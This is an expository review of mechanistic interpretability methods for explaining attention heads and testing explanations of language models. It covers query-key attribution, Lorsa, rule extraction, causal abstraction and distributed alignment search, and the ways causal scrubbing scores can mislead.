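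For the second "Aunt", the features suggest a less mechanical process than the standard account of induction. The relevant heads seemed to search both for any name and for names of aunts and uncles. The earlier step, which moves information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", also depended on content. Features for first names at the query interacted with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the key. A strict previous-token head would not use either set of features, though Kamath and colleagues left the effect of position for later work.

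They tested this account by changing features only where the chosen heads compute their keys. When they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names instead. To get this effect, they had to remove the features in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending, which also makes single-head ablations hard to interpret.

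Describing attention with a single pair of features is still a simplification. When the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", one interaction matches "Mary" with the token after "Mary", and another matches names of aunts and uncles. The heads also seem to have a general bias towards names. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture "a dramatic oversimplification". They label heads by their role on one prompt and do not expect that role to hold across a broader range of text.

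In another case, the method was used to study how the model answers when asked whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they clashed. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". This counted against the obvious explanation, since the model did not clearly work out the banana's colour and compare it with the answer.

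This is good causal evidence for particular prompts, but it does not measure how well the method explains attention overall. The terms always add up to the real attention score because they include the error. Error nodes also blocked some of the tracing. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found features that mark the correct answer, but could not trace in any depth how the model had computed them.

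The bigger omission is competition between positions. If a head can attend to only two positions, with scores of 3 and 0, the first gets about 95% of the attention. If the second score rises to 3, the first position gets only 50%, although its score and every term in it are unchanged. Explaining why a head attended to one token can therefore require explaining why another token scored low. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the terms at every position, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory ones.

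In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) handle competition for attention by using the final attention weight. They split the output of every earlier component into directions that the head's query and key matrices can read. They remove these signals, starting with the one that contributes most to the weight, until the weight falls below a threshold. Every removed signal helped maintain the weight, but the test doesn't show that these signals would be enough on their own.

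One task asks the model to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. In Gemma-2 2B, a Google model, the new method reduced the average circuit for this task from 688 components to 87, and from 7,086 connections to 215. A language model then wrote a short description of each connection's signal, and a separate test checked whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random ones. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

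Franco and colleagues also found that the same head can receive systematically different signals on different versions of the task. In GPT-2, the circuits depended strongly on the order of the names. A head's label can therefore be accurate for one kind of prompt and wrong for another, even within the same task.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for readable structure by dividing the space shared by a head's queries and keys into small subspaces in which matching features produce high attention scores. Some of these subspaces correspond to categories of meaning, and the method can attribute a head's scores to them.

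### Replacing heads with thousands of smaller ones

A single head may be the wrong unit to describe, because one head may do several jobs and several heads may share one job. Researchers call this attention superposition. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lorsa, a method that replaces each attention layer with a much larger set of simpler heads. Lorsa uses about 6,000 heads in place of the 12 in each layer of Pythia-160M, and about 32,000 in place of the 32 in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Only 64 or 128 of these heads are active at any one token, and each can write along only one direction.

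Many of the new heads have narrow descriptions. One performs induction only for the word "you", a job that two of the original heads had shared almost equally. In Llama, three heads jointly identify the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three. The conference version (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds induction heads that work on characters within tokens.

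He et al. trained the replacement, Lorsa, to reproduce the original layer's output. When they compared ways to start the training, the best version left 11.2% of the variance in that output unexplained. To measure readability, they asked a language model to describe a head and then predict its activations from the description. In 24 comparisons with features from sparse autoencoders, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and significantly lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

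It is hard to know how serious the missing 11.2% is, because squared error doesn't distinguish variation that later layers don't use, like most of the output of head 0.0 in the parenthesis checker, from something the model needs. The errors tend to be large on the same tokens where a sparse autoencoder does badly, so they are not random. He and colleagues suggest that both methods may miss the same rare, dense or nonlinear structure.

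Each new head has a one-dimensional output, but its queries and keys, which determine where it attends, have as many dimensions as in the original model. Performance fell sharply when the researchers used fewer. To save parameters, groups of heads share query and key matrices, so a layer of Pythia has 6,000 heads but only 96 separate attention patterns. He and colleagues acknowledge that this casts doubt on whether one can understand each head independently.

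Most of the trained heads stayed inactive, and an early search for pairs of heads that work together, such as a previous-token head and an induction head, failed. The method did recover a clear induction circuit in a two-layer toy transformer when the MLPs were replaced too. For larger models, it has so far produced many readable parts but not an equally readable account of how they combine.

### Writing attention as rules

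In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) sought descriptions explicit enough to give a yes or no answer on new text. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and looked for rules that predict when each output feature is active.

The simplest kind of rule, a skip-gram rule, has the form "if A appears earlier and the current token is B, the feature is active". For example, one feature in the first layer follows the rule "If … then". Two scores identify these rules. The attention score measures how strongly a feature at the current token draws attention to a feature at an earlier token. The value score measures how much the earlier feature, once attended to, raises or lowers the output feature. A rule requires both scores to be positive.

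The dictionary of input features has 24,576 entries, so there are about 600 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues narrow these to 10,000 for each output feature and rank them by their weights or by their estimated effect on the output. About 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. The fit tends to be worse in higher layers, where features also need more rules. Each rule is readable, but a list of 100 is much more complicated than a description such as "this head attends to the previous token".

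Some features also need absence rules. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://", unless the address contains "twitter". The value score of "://" is 0.119 and that of "twitter" is −0.007, so "twitter" hardly lowers the feature directly. But "twitter" has a higher attention score (0.097 compared with 0.079), so it draws attention away from "://". If each received half the attention weight, the average value score would fall from 0.119 to 0.056.

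Over a quarter of first-layer features have such a distractor, by the lowest figure Friedman and colleagues give. Adding the distracting word to the start of a text lowered the feature's activation, and more copies lowered it further. People who label features from the examples that activate them most strongly are likely to miss these rules, because those examples show only where the feature is active. Friedman and colleagues also found a few counting rules. For example, one feature responds more strongly when "games" appears several times.

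Their test of skip-gram rules has a similar weakness. For each feature, they checked whether the rules could distinguish the texts that activated it most from random texts that did not activate it at all. Few random texts are near misses, such as a Twitter address in the example above, so rules that predict a feature too often can still score well, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. The test also doesn't measure how active a feature is.

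The method assumes that the features that attract a head's attention also determine what the head writes. This assumption fails for the simplest label, the previous-token head, where position attracts the attention but the content of the token determines the output. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active when the previous token is an adjective, and leave rules of this kind to future work.

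### A good match and a useless head

Showing that a rule predicts a feature does not show that the rule can replace the head. Hayes and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing heads' attention patterns with those generated by their Python programs, starting with the best-matched heads. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on simple children's stories rose by as little as 16% on average, an increase of about 0.15 in log loss.

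A language model wrote each program from one head's attention patterns, but for 96% of heads in GPT-2, the best match was a program written for a different head. In TinyLlama, choosing from the whole library of programs raised the average match from 0.28 to 0.67.

As a control, Hayes and colleagues also deleted the same heads in the same order. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs did at every level they tested. In TinyLlama, the two had indistinguishable effects until about a quarter of the heads had been deleted or replaced. Hayes and colleagues think the heads that the programs match best are largely attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token and contribute little. Such heads are easy to describe, but even a wrong description would barely affect the model, so this test could hardly reveal the error.

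The same problem weakens their results on question answering. Programs could replace 30% to 40% of heads without significantly lowering accuracy, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs capture those heads' roles almost completely. But deleting the heads worked about as well until roughly half were removed in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Over that range, the benchmarks provide little evidence that the programs describe anything the models need. Once the replacements included heads that matter for the benchmarks, the programs did better than deletion, but accuracy began to fall. Hayes and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to heads that their programs match poorly.

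## How does causal abstraction test the same kind of claim?

Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should be harmless if the hypothesis is right, so a component that the model ignores can pass under almost any description. Causal abstraction, developed by Geiger and colleagues, also uses swaps that should change the output in a way the explanation predicts.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

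Causal abstraction treats both the network and its explanation as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from other variables. The network is the low-level model, with its activations as variables, and the explanation is the high-level model, a simple algorithm with variables such as whether the first number exceeds 3.

An alignment connects the two models by assigning each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons and a function that maps the activations of those neurons to a value of the variable. Some neurons may belong to no group.

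An intervention overrides a variable's rule and sets its value directly. Let *L* be the network, *H* the algorithm and *i* an intervention on the network. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if

τ(*L* under *i*) = *H* under ω(*i*)

for every intervention that the alignment can translate. Here τ translates the state of the whole network into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention. A researcher can therefore intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out in the algorithm, and end up in the same place.

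Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment combines three simplifications: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. In Redwood's example with three numbers, this would mean ignoring node C, treating all the neurons in node A as a single variable, and treating 5 and 8 as the same value because both exceed 3.

### Making the same swap twice

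An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the base input but sets one group of neurons to the activations they have on the source input. The researcher then does the same to the corresponding variable in the algorithm and compares the network's output with the algorithm's.

In the earlier OR algorithm, A tests whether the first number exceeds 3, and B tests whether the second does. If the source input is (2, 9, 1), A is false.

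- With the base (8, 0, 4), the ordinary answer is True. After A's value comes from the source, both tests are false, so the network's answer should change to False.
- With the base (5, 6, 7), the ordinary answer is also True. B is still true after the swap, so the answer should not change.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA measures how often the two agree on ordinary inputs.

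The earlier network, which adds the first two numbers and answers True if the sum is above 7, shows how the score treats a wrong algorithm. Suppose each of these numbers is 1, 5 or 8, and we leave out (1, 5) and (5, 1), the only pairs on which adding and OR disagree. The network and the OR algorithm then agree on all seven remaining pairs. But there are 49 ways to choose a base and a source for a swap at A, and eight of them combine a 5 with a 1. The sum is then 6, so the network answers False where the algorithm gives True. The IIA is 41/49, or 84%. In two of the eight failures, the answer should have changed but didn't, and in the other six it changed when it shouldn't have.

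The score is high for the same reason as the 88% in the parenthesis study: the right and wrong rules usually agree.

IIA is also weaker than the exact definition because it compares only final outputs. If the algorithm includes a variable that never affects its answer, no swap can show whether the network computes that variable. Even a score of 100% therefore doesn't prove that the algorithm is an exact abstraction.

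### Degrees of faithfulness

Trained networks rarely match a simple algorithm exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate causal abstraction. The researcher has to choose a measure of similarity between the network's result and the algorithm's, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the similarities in one number.

For IIA, the similarity is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and the statistic is the average. Someone more worried about rare failures could use the worst case instead, which would give the adding network a score of 0. Geiger and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the use. For safety, someone might need a perfectly faithful explanation on some kinds of input and care less about the rest.

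### Where the two methods disagree

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions both replace activations with ones from other inputs, but they differ in what they replace and what they compare.

| | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | Only those that should be harmless | Also those that should change the answer |
| Comparison | Average result with and without swaps | Network's output and algorithm's output after each swap |
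| Choice of inputs | The hypothesis and dataset determine how to draw them | The researcher chooses a distribution |
| Components outside the hypothesis | Run on random inputs | Keep running on the base input |
| Component with several readers | Can send each reader a value from a different input | Sends every reader the same value |

Because of these differences, each method accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects.

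Causal scrubbing can miss a false claim about an idle component. Suppose node C computes the whole OR, node D copies C's output, and nothing reads A or B, but a researcher claims that A and B perform the two tests, C computes the OR, and D outputs True if any of the three is true. Causal scrubbing replaces C's activation only with ones from inputs on which the OR has the same value, so D's output is still correct and the loss doesn't change. An interchange intervention exposes the mistake by replacing A's activation on the base input (1, 1, 4) with the one from (5, 6, 7). If the claim were true, D would now output True, but the network still outputs False.

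Interchange interventions can miss other mistakes if researchers swap only one variable at a time, as they did in early work. Suppose a network makes five identical copies of the test "*x* is between 5 and 10" and takes a majority vote. Researchers wrongly hypothesize that two copies test only whether *x* is at least 5, two test only whether it is at most 10, and one tests both, with the output True if at least four of the five tests succeed. A single swap can change only one vote, which is never enough to change the output of either the network or the hypothesized algorithm. Both still give the correct answer for the base input, so the IIA is 100%.

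Causal scrubbing makes many swaps at once. With a dataset of 2, 7 and 20, the hypothesis implies that 7 and 20 are interchangeable at the first two copies, because both are at least 5, and that 7 and 2 are interchangeable at the next two. But every copy in the real model outputs False for both 2 and 20, so when the reference input is 7, each of those four copies votes False half the time. The scrubbed model then gives the right answer in only 11 of 16 runs.

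Researchers can also expose this mistake with interchange interventions if they swap two variables together. With 7 as the base, they can give the first two copies their activations on 2. The algorithm then has only three successful tests and answers False, while the network still has a majority for True. Geiger and colleagues use a definition that allows several swaps at once, each with its own source.

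Splitting the graph into a tree can still make causal scrubbing stricter, because an ordinary interchange intervention cannot give different values of B to two nodes that use it. Recursive interchange interventions reduce this difference by setting one of those nodes to a value it took during an earlier intervention. Ordinary interchange interventions take much less compute, though, since each needs only one run for the base and one for each source.

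### Finding a variable spread over many neurons

A network may spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also helps to encode other things. In that case no group of neurons will isolate the variable, so distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions in activation space instead.

Let **h** be a layer's activations on the base input and **s** its activations on the source. Let **R** be a matrix whose *k* rows are perpendicular directions of length one. The swap replaces **h** with

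**h** + **R**ᵀ(**Rs** − **Rh**).

This copies the source's values along the *k* directions and leaves the rest of the base activations alone.

For example, suppose two neurons encode a number as the sum of their activations. The direction (1, 1)/√2 then captures the number. If the activations are (3, 1) on the base and (0, 6) on the source, swapping the component along this direction produces (4, 2), which has the source's sum, 6, and the base's difference, 2. Swapping only one neuron would produce (0, 1) or (3, 6), with a sum of 1 or 9.

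Researchers train **R** while keeping the network's weights fixed. They make many swaps, compare the network's output with the algorithm's after each one, and adjust **R** to reduce the disagreement. They then measure IIA on swaps not used in training.

This makes it easier for a hypothesis to succeed. A researcher who names a component in advance can be wrong about where the variable is, but DAS searches for whichever directions make the algorithm fit best. However, because DAS can only rotate the activations, it finds variables only if the network encodes them in linear subspaces. The linear representation hypothesis claims that networks generally do so.

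Geiger and colleagues worry that this assumption is too restrictive, because some simple recurrent networks have features that no rotation can separate. Their theory allows any invertible map between the activations and a new set of variables, and they treat whether a particular map is useful as an experimental question.

### What happens when any map is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that this freedom has a high price. They prove that a suitable map can match a network to any algorithm that gives the same answers, provided that five assumptions hold:

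- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm one of its own, with at least one left over in each layer.
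- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They show that the second is almost certain to hold for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in theory, since some language models may be unable to produce some outputs, but they think this is rare in practice.

The adding network shows why the theorem is plausible. After a swap that combines a 5 with a 1, the network would normally add them and answer False. But the researcher has to use the map to turn the altered variables back into activations. A flexible enough map can turn this combination into activations that no real input produces, such as those for (9, 9), and the network then answers True. If the map does this for every combination where adding and the OR give different answers, the IIA rises to 100%, even though the network still only adds and the OR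 comes from the map.

Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, because constructing the map requires complete information about the network. The theorem doesn't imply that training would find such a map, so they tested that separately.

Their first task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors have the same relation, meaning that the vectors match in both pairs or differ in both. A small three-layer network did this with over 99% accuracy. The natural algorithm checks each pair for equality, then compares the results. When the researchers used rotations to map this algorithm onto the network, IIA dropped substantially in the third layer, which would usually suggest that the network no longer stores the two results separately there. With a nonlinear map, an invertible neural network with ten layers, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached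 over 80% IIA even on networks with random weights.

An algorithm that only copies the first vector to an inner variable was harder to fit, scoring around 50% with every kind of map. The theorem guarantees that a better map exists, and further experiments suggested that the nonlinear map was too small to express it.

The second task was the kind of sentence completion that Franco and colleagues studied, in which the model must name the recipient. The researchers used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and an algorithm whose one inner variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but a nonlinear map reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size.

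In the largest model, an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The scores of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

### How to restrict the map

Those Pythia results are a good reason to prefer rotations, but not a conclusive one. Rotations are appropriate only if the network encodes the variable linearly, and a method that assumes this cannot easily test it. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can partly learn the task. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards the linear hypothesis but cannot justify this formally.

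A better check is to test a map on unfamiliar inputs. The nonlinear maps did well on ordinary held-out examples, but their IIA was low when the training and test sentences used different names. A map that had found a variable for the order of the names should work regardless of which names are used.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) relates the choice of map to an older problem in the philosophy of mind. Early accounts held that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping matches its states to those of the computation. Critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find, which convinced many philosophers that the criteria had to be stricter. The paper argues that the most useful way to approach these questions is through generalisation and prediction.

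Causal scrubbing has a similar weakness because researchers can rewrite the model's graph so freely. Both tests are informative only if something limits how researchers may describe the network. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity when there is no good reason to assume linearity. At a minimum, researchers should compare the IIA on a trained network with the IIA that the same kind of map achieves on an untrained one.

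### Different algorithms for different inputs

Even with a well-chosen map, the algorithm usually matches the network only partially. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) points out that if 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm might be mostly right or completely misleading.

An earlier solution was to look for inputs on which the algorithm works perfectly. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a graph of 1,000 examples in which a line connects two examples if swaps between them succeed in both directions. The researchers then looked for the largest group in which every example was connected to every other. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid because a single failed swap disqualifies a group.

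They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, each from 1 to 10, and it solved the task perfectly. Each candidate algorithm had one inner variable, which held a single number, the sum of two numbers, or the sum of all three. To test the algorithm that computes *X* + *Y* first, one could take 4 + 2 + 8 as the base and 3 + 9 + 7 as the source. Replacing the base's partial sum, 6, with the source's, 12, should change the answer from 14 to 20.

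DAS was used to search for each variable in every layer, with up to 256 directions in the residual stream. It could find the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the complete sum at layer 11. Between those layers, none of the informative algorithms fitted perfectly. The algorithm that adds *X* and *Y* first fitted better than those that start with another pair, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can use *X*, but not *Z*, when it processes *Y*.

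The algorithm with the complete sum scored 100% at every layer, but it is trivial because it doesn't describe how the model computes the sum.

Pîslar and colleagues therefore combined algorithms by assigning different inputs to each. For example, a combined hypothesis could be that the model adds *X* and *Y* first when *X* is at most 3, and adds *Y* and *Z* first when *X* is between 4 and 6. The remaining inputs would be assigned to the trivial algorithm. For each input, only the variables of its assigned algorithm are active.

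They measure faithfulness by IIA, and the strength of a hypothesis by how many inputs it explains:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial algorithm) / (all inputs).

To find a strong hypothesis at a given level of faithfulness, they use a greedy procedure:

1. For each algorithm, swap its variable between every pair of inputs in both directions. Give the pair a score of 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does, and 0 if neither does.
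2. Sort the inputs by how well they score with the others, then add them to a group as long as the group's average stays above a threshold, such as 0.95.
3. Keep the algorithm with the largest group, remove those inputs, and repeat with the inputs that are left.
4. When no algorithm can meet the threshold on the remaining inputs, assign them to the trivial one.

The researchers applied this to layer 7 on the addition task. At thresholds of 0.9 and above, combinations explained more inputs than their individual algorithms did, and combining all the candidates worked best. The advantage disappeared at a threshold of 0.8.

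The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as ¬(¬*X* ∧ *Y*), which is true unless *X* is false and *Y* is true. There are 64 possible inputs. One strategy is to evaluate the part inside the brackets, then apply the outer negation. Another is to move the negation inside, which turns this expression into *X* ∨ ¬*Y*. Each candidate algorithm stored one intermediate result from one of these strategies, or one part of the input.

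At layer 10, with a required IIA of 100%, no single algorithm explained more than half of the inputs. One combination of algorithms explained 75%. Another, which used either the operator in front of *X* or the value of *X* after both negations, explained 88%, although each of its two parts explained less than half. At a required IIA of 80%, every algorithm and every combination explained all 64 inputs.

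In that last result, several different accounts of the same layer all pass on every input at 80%, so a moderate score like this gives no reason to prefer one of them. Each expression is only true or false, and many swaps leave that answer unchanged whichever variable the network uses.

The measure of strength partly fills a gap in causal scrubbing, for which Chan and colleagues had no formal measure of specificity. Researchers can now compare equally faithful hypotheses by how many inputs each covers. But strength only counts inputs, so an algorithm that merely stores *X* gets as much credit for an input as one that explains most of the calculation.

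The scores for combined hypotheses are also somewhat inflated. The procedure uses the same swaps to assign inputs to algorithms and to calculate the IIA, and it never scores swaps between inputs in different groups. A combination could therefore reach 100% without predicting what happens when a partial result from one group is used in a calculation in another.

Combining algorithms can also make an explanation harder to read. A rule such as "when *X* is at most 3" is easy to state, but the greedy procedure picks inputs one by one and may produce groups that follow no simple rule. The full hypothesis must then list which inputs belong to which algorithm, much as the adjusted account of head 0.0 needed 400 fitted values. Such a list is manageable for 64 logical expressions, but for ordinary text a researcher would need a rule that also assigns untested sentences to an algorithm.

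## How far can the score be trusted?

### Worse than a constant guess

The full explanation of the parenthesis checker, tested in experiment 4, recovered 72% of the loss. It is tempting to read this as saying that the explanation covers nearly three quarters of what the model does. But as mentioned earlier, its loss of 1.22 is worse than the loss from always giving "balanced" a probability of 26%, which is

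−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) ≈ 0.57.

On the scale that Chan and colleagues used, the constant guess scores 1 − 0.57/4.30, or about 87%.

It scores so well because the shuffled-label baseline is much worse than ignorance. Moving the zero point to the constant guess gives a very different impression of the same experiments:

| Experiment | Loss | Score with shuffled labels as 0% | Score with the constant guess as 0% |
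|---|---|---|---|
| 1b | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| 1a | 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| 2b | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| 3b | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
| 3a | 0.97 | 77% | −69% |
| 4 | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

Only experiment 1b clearly beats the constant guess. Experiments 1a and 2b do so by little more than the sampling error.

The experiments rank in the same order in both columns because a new baseline only shifts and stretches the scale. Comparisons such as the one between 1a and 1b therefore still hold.

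A co-author later acknowledged in a comment that the final hypothesis did worse than a constant guess, and said that the write-up should probably have included the comparison. The comment defended the result by explaining that causal scrubbing preserves the variation in the model's activations. Because this model is very confident, the scrubbed model stays confident even when the swaps have made it wrong. The co-author expected that fitting one scaling factor and one shift to the scrubbed model's output would bring the loss well below that of a constant guess.

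A rough calculation partly supports this defence. The scrubbed model in experiment 4 gives the right answer 82% of the time. If it gave the same answers but always with 82% confidence, its loss would be −(0.82 ln 0.82 + 0.18 ln 0.18), or about 0.47, which is slightly better than 0.57. A proper fit might do better, since it could treat "balanced" and "unbalanced" answers differently.

A commenter objected that outsiders have little reason to care about scores worse than a constant guess until someone justifies them at length. This seems a fair criticism of the headline percentage. The explanation preserves information about the string, but 72% doesn't show how much.

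### A different zero in the induction study

Redwood chose shuffled labels because it wanted to explain why the model makes its guesses. A constant guess can't be a hypothesis about this model, because swapping the model's own confident answers would never produce one.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* addresses a narrower question, so it defines 0% differently, as the loss when the two induction heads run on unrelated text. That loss is only 0.053 above the original loss of 0.160. On this scale, the standard account of induction scored 35%.

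Suppose the researchers had instead put 0% at a loss of 2.160, which is 2 above the original. The standard account would then score about 98%, even though neither the account nor the model had changed. Running the induction heads on unrelated text, which effectively discards their contribution, would score 97%. So an explanation that scores 35% in one study could easily be better than one that scores 72% in the other, and we can't tell which is better from the scores alone.

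Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, came to a similar view. He wrote in a comment on Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret, a few months on, was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores, and added, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%. The actual scores seemed low enough that he called the explanations partially correct, and he thought they could plausibly be either good enough for practical purposes or close to useless. He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them instead.

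In a later review, Shlegeris still considered the metric by far the most reasonable one available. He thought people had avoided it partly because it exposed how unimpressive their explanations were. The method does not always produce low scores, though. A reply to the review mentioned some successes on toy models, including an existing account of how a small network does modular arithmetic, which held up quite well under a hand-made version of the test.

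### A stronger claim with a better score

A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so it should usually score lower. Experiments 3c and 3d on the parenthesis checker did the opposite.

Both start from experiment 3a, in which head 2.1 can receive the residual stream at each position from any string with the same plain horizon result at that position. The residual stream there is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of two attention layers and two MLPs. Chan and colleagues added the claim that only attention layer 0 and the two MLPs supply the horizon result, so the embedding and attention layer 1 should be unimportant.

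In one of the two experiments, the researchers took the three important terms together from one string with the right horizon result, and the two unimportant terms from a random string. Loss recovered rose from 77% to 81%. In the other, they took each important term from a separate string with the right result, and the unimportant terms from a fourth, random string. Loss recovered rose to 84%. On the longest strings, head 2.1 was then reading from about 160 strings at once, and the model did better than when the head read from about 40.

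The false alarms that hurt experiment 3a explain this. If the whole residual stream at a position comes from one string with stray evidence of imbalance, that evidence arrives intact and can flip the answer. If each term comes from a different string, most terms probably carry no such evidence, and whatever the others carry may be too weak to matter. Chan and colleagues say the signal was "washed out" in some cases.

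A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 2% of the strings that could supply a position contain a stray signal, spread equally over four terms, and head 2.1 reacts if at least two of the four terms contain it. When all four terms come from one string, the chance of a false alarm is 2% per position, which gives the 55% over 40 positions from earlier. When the terms come from four different strings, stray signals are just as common, but at least two of the strings must contain one to cause a false alarm. The chance therefore falls to about 0.23% per position, or 9% over 40 positions.

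Chan and colleagues concluded that the gains were not legitimate. If the more specific hypothesis is right, the four terms can come from different strings or all from the same string. Taking them all from the same string is experiment 3a, which recovered only 77%. The same hypothesis can therefore score 77%, 81% or 84%, depending on which permitted swaps the researcher makes.

Other sampling details also affect the loss. In 3c and 3d, the researchers sampled the unimportant terms separately for each position. The loss got worse when they instead took the output of attention layer 1 from one string for all positions. If they had run only this version, they could not have separated the effect of treating that layer as unimportant from the effect of keeping its positions together.

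The same thing happens in the one-neuron model described earlier, whose prediction contains an interference term 2*γδx*₁*x*₂. This term adds 4*γ*²*δ*² to the expected squared error. A researcher can write it as two equal halves, *γδx*₁*x*₂ + *γδx*₁*x*₂, and draw each half from a different random input. The halves then vary independently and together add only 2*γ*²*δ*². With *k* equal pieces, the interference adds 4*γ*²*δ*²/*k*, so splitting the term finely enough could make it almost disappear. The scrubbed model would then look better than the real one, so the hypothesis could omit something useful without any visible loss.

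This weakens the case for the adjusted proportion, *p*_adj, because a gain as large as the one it produced can evidently be spurious. But experiment 3b draws one string per position, as 3a does, so extra averaging cannot explain its improvement. Head 0.0's attention pattern and head 2.1's effect on the output, both observed outside the scrubbing experiments, are also better evidence for *p*_adj than the 84% score is.

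### Mistakes that cancel

Independent sampling is one way to hide a mistake. A hypothesis can also omit two things whose effects on the loss cancel.

Redwood Research gives the example of a model in which some heads apply a rule of thumb and others inhibit it when it might not apply. In GPT-2's circuit for naming the recipient in a sentence, for instance, some heads lower the probability of the name that the others promote. On a dataset where the rule always works, these inhibitory heads only raise the loss. Suppose they raise it by 0.1, and another component lowers it by 0.1. A hypothesis that leaves out both can score 100%, because the two effects cancel out.

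Readers suggested comparing the scrubbed model's outputs with the original model's, instead of comparing average losses. This catches cases where the two models make different mistakes but have the same average loss. One author pointed out that it doesn't solve the problem of inhibition, because a helpful component and an inhibitory one can also cancel each other in the output.

Other researchers have tried causal scrubbing on small artificial graphs whose correct explanation they knew. In the first test, a graph added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers tested one hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. The method worked well, with practically no loss for orders that produced the same partial sums as the true one, and greater loss for orders that got more of the partial sums wrong.

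It failed on a graph that adds several numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then wrongly adds 2 to the total. The average absolute error is therefore 2. The false hypothesis says that the graph ignores the last number, so the algorithm can take that number from any other input. The possible results are:

- In half of the runs, the replacement equals the original, and the error stays at 2.
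- In a quarter, −1 replaces 1. The total drops by 2, which happens to correct the graph's mistake, so the error is 0.
- In a quarter, 1 replaces −1, and the error is 4.

The average loss is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though it is wrong about which inputs the graph uses. The losses on individual examples reveal the problem, since half of those losses change by 2. Squared error would too, because its average would rise from 4 to 6. Researchers at Redwood told the people who ran these tests that they had also started looking at losses on individual examples.

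This kind of cancellation requires a model that makes mistakes, because a swap can only improve an example that already has some loss. The parenthesis checker is almost perfect on its dataset, so gains on some strings can't hide losses on others. But its accuracy didn't prevent the spurious gains in 3c and 3d, where the cancellation happened inside the scrubbed model.

Another graph in these tests checks whether 1/*x*₀ is less than 1/*x*₁, while in the hypothesis the whole check is a single node that tests whether *x*₀ is greater than *x*₁. The inputs were digits from 1 to 9, for which the two tests always agree, so the loss was zero. With 2 and −1 they would disagree, because 2 is greater than −1 but 1/2 is not less than −1. The hypothesis doesn't specify the steps inside the node, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the graph compares the numbers directly, and then make a wrong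 prediction about negative inputs.

Confusing two correlated features, as experiment 1a did with the plain and stricter count tests, is a milder version of the same problem. Redwood Research says explanations are often partially correct in this way, and that how much it matters depends on how reliable the explanation has to be. The mistake would lower the score much more on a dataset where the two features often disagree, so the score also depends on whether researchers included such inputs.

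### An adversary who can add detail

As a remedy, Redwood proposes letting someone else attack the hypothesis. This adversary can add correlations or components that the original left out, and tries to change the scrubbed loss as much as possible. The additions should make little difference if the original hypothesis already included everything that matters. But if it left out an inhibitory head, for example, the adversary can add that head and show that the loss rises.

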